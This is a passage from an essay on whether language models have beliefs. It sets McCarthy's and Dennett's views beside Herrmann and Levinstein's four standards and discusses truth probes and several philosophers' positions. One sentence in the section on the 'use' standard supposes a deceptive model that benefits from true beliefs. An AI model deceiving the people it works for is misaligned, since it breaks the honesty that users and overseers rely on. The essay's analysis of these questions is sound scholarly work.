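The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a similar view. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which McCarthy summarised in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*. In the physical stance, we work from a thing's parts and the laws they obey. In the design stance, we work from its purpose. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or circuits, although we need the physical stance to repair it. In the intentional stance, we ascribe beliefs and goals to the thing and predict that it will act on them. Dennett also mentioned an astrological stance, in which anyone can predict a person's future from the stars at his birth, but the predictions are worthless.

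In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett turned this into an account of what belief is. Something is a believer if we can reliably predict much of what it does by taking the intentional stance. Even a thermostat qualifies in a small way, but its beliefs are hardly about anything, because the same device could control a boiler or the speed of a car. As we give it more sensors and more things it can do, fewer situations fit its internal organisation, until it is natural to say that its states are about this room and its temperature. Dennett thought there was no point in this process at which imitation belief becomes real.

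McCarthy's stated aims were more practical. He was trying to design intelligent programs, which would have to ascribe beliefs to people and other programs to get information and cooperation from them. He therefore wanted conditions that somebody could eventually write in logic and build into a program. He thought the debate over what belief really is could wait, because settling it would take more technical knowledge than anyone had. Besides prediction, he wanted a good belief predicate to account for changes in the machine's internal state.

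In his 1986 letter to Dennett, McCarthy treated the two of them as allies against Searle. Dennett had just argued that even human intentionality is derived, since natural selection designed us much as engineers design machines. McCarthy objected only to Dennett's use of artefacts with more than one interpretation, such as a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If its owner moves it to Panama, it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. The same internal state then registers a different coin, so nothing inside the machine determines what that state is about.

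McCarthy replied that such cases are rare and depend on some symmetry in the problem, and that any reasonably elaborate robot would have only one interpretation. He enclosed two coded sentences, each with a second solution that makes just as much sense. One was "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). Because "m" appears only once in the sentence and "f" not at all, "mort" could also be decoded as "fort" ("strong"). As McCarthy expected, nearly all of the message has only one reading, but the reader can't tell whether the prisoner is alive.

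### Four standards for language models

McCarthy's criteria don't require a machine's beliefs to be true, or to be represented in the machine as sentences or in any other particular form. Herrmann and Levinstein think that criteria for language models should address both truth and representation. They propose four standards that an internal state must meet, to a reasonable degree, before we call it belief-like.

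They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't work well on it. For example, economists can pay a person according to how good her forecasts are. If she says that the probability of rain is *x*, she gets 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't. Suppose she privately thinks that the probability is 0.7. She then expects to receive

1 − 0.7(1 − *x*)² − 0.3*x²*

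which is highest when *x* is 0.7, so honesty pays best. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models showed too little behaviour to go on, since they only produced text and didn't plan far ahead. That was reasonable in 2024, but models now carry out long tasks as agents, so observers have much more to work with. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person.

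| Standard | What it demands | Closest condition in McCarthy's list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What we read from the state is mostly true, on subjects where the model should know the answer | None |
| Coherence | The beliefs are nearly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" | Consistency and, in part, obvious consequences |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state marks truth in every subject | None, though economy also favours general rules |
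| Use | The model relies on the state when it works out what to write | Doing what it believes will achieve its goals |

Herrmann and Levinstein require **accuracy** because they want beliefs to explain why language models do so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would be fairer to a model trained on bad data, but reasonableness is much harder to test. They don't expect a model to be right about everything. We start with subjects on which it should be accurate and look for false beliefs later, just as we would start with chairs and rain to learn what a foreign speaker believes. The model that Slocum and colleagues taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F could still meet the accuracy requirement on geography.

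High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because it may have learned to detect something that merely goes along with truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes scored well. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements never contained "not". When they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would get about 50%), even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

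If a probe reads different beliefs from "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", we can't say what the model believes about the cup. Herrmann and Levinstein agree with Davidson that we can't make sense of something as a believer unless it is somewhat coherent. We can also test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but we know it is either even or odd, so we can check whether a model's beliefs about it are consistent.

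Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train a probe without telling it which statements were true. The probe gives a probability *p*⁺ to a statement and *p*⁻ to its negation, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. But a probe can also score zero by detecting what is true in some imaginary world, or what most Westerners believe, because they generally believe either a statement or its negation and not both. Herrmann and Levinstein also found that the method was unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

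Uniformity means that a model represents truth in the same way across subjects. Researchers need this because they train probes on subjects where they know the answers, but want to use them on subjects where they don't. There is some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that truth could correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity even for closely related statements, such as plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for our convenience, and that better tools may reveal a pattern that simple probes miss. A model that represented truth in many different ways would still have beliefs in some sense. McCarthy would presumably have ascribed beliefs to it, since he never asked how a machine stores them.

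The **use** criterion requires a state to affect what the model writes, since a state could match the truth perfectly and have no effect. Researchers test for use by changing the state and checking whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the hypothetical example of a model that recommends the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If we push the state for "75 is bigger than 50" from true towards false, and the model then recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper", the state was probably functioning as a belief. This test is hard to apply in general because what a model writes also depends on its goals. A deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one.

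The four standards sort the earlier cases better than McCarthy's list does. A thermostat does well on accuracy because its strip follows the temperature, and on use because bending the strip by hand turns on the heat. But it has no state for "the room is too cold and the window is open", and its states concern only one subject. Block's machine fails on use because no state in it plays the part of a belief across many replies. The standards give someone who shares Searle's intuitions about both machines reasons for them that don't involve nervous systems.

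Unlike McCarthy, Herrmann and Levinstein have no preference for ascribing fewer beliefs and don't say how a model's beliefs should change over time. They leave the second question open partly because philosophers agree less about it and partly because researchers had hardly begun to measure such changes.

### What would count as evidence?

Suppose a chatbot tells a visitor that the city museum is closed on Mondays. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot believes this and about what we should examine to find out.

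Interpretationists would look at what the system does. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. To apply it, we should check whether the chatbot also avoids Mondays when it plans the visitor's week, and advises a friend of hers to go on Tuesday. On this view, experiments like Smolin and Wilder's are the right kind of evidence, and they favour ascribing beliefs to the most capable models. A probe could help us guess what the system will do, but its failure wouldn't show that the system has no beliefs. This position is the closest to McCarthy's, and Block's table is a problem for it too.

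David Chalmers (2025) puts more weight on a system's internal workings. He argues that researchers who study the mechanisms of AI systems should aim to describe those systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that the museum is closed or wanting to be helpful. His ideal is a "thought log", a running record of all the relevant attitudes a system has. In the museum example, we would look for an internal state with that content and check that it plays the right part in producing the answer. Probes are a start, but each one detects only what somebody trained it to detect, so even a large collection would fall well short of a log. Chalmers also needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content, which raises Dretske's question again.

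Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we already have enough evidence that models like ChatGPT have beliefs. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and argue that these are literally true. They then draw on connections between mental capacities, arguing that answering a question is a sign of knowing the answer and that whoever knows something believes it. In their view, made-up facts and mistakes in reasoning don't count heavily against this, because people make such mistakes too. They reject arguments that begin with how the models work inside or with a particular theory of mind.

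Their argument depends on its first step. A cash machine also answers a question when it displays a balance, and the delivery cart answered one about door 3. If those answers are literal too, the argument implies that both machines have beliefs. McCarthy would have welcomed this conclusion, but many people would take it as a reason to doubt the first step. If those answers are not literal, we need to explain how the chatbot's answer differs, which is hard to do without referring to how the chatbot works or how widely it can use what it says.

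Murray Shanahan takes a more sceptical view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When we ask a bare language model who first walked on the moon, he says, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text people have written. He accepts "belief" as a convenient shorthand, but he argues that a believer in the full sense must be able to check its beliefs against the world and change them when the evidence goes against them. A bare model can't do this because it has no access to the world.

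Herrmann and Levinstein object that Shanahan infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people keep track of the truth about many things because it helps. Keeping track of what is true may also make it easier for a model to predict text. This is a good answer to the claim that a text predictor can't have beliefs, but it doesn't meet the demand for contact with the world. For that, the chatbot would have to look up the museum's opening hours, find a notice that it now opens on Mondays, and correct itself. Many chatbots can now search the web, so Shanahan's strictest doubts apply to the bare model but not to every system that companies have built around it.

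The philosopher Keith Frankish accepts the intentional stance but is still doubtful about machine belief. Jessica describes his view in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a blog post about McCarthy's 1983 article. Frankish thinks a chatbot would be useless if we couldn't treat it as having beliefs and desires, but that the only desire we need to ascribe to it is to play the game of human conversation. On this view, a retired model that asks for its own blog is making a move in that game. Unlike a person's statements, a chatbot's are mostly unconnected to the other things it does.

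This is an argument from economy, and McCarthy would have had to take it seriously. It works better for desires than for beliefs. A system that only wants to play the conversation game still has to know what a good move is, and when somebody asks about opening hours, that depends on when the museum is open. We can therefore explain what the system says without the wish for a blog, but we still need the belief about Mondays. Frankish's point about other behaviour is stronger, but it depends on what the system can do. If the system also books the tickets, and books them for Tuesday, its behaviour supports its statement about Mondays.
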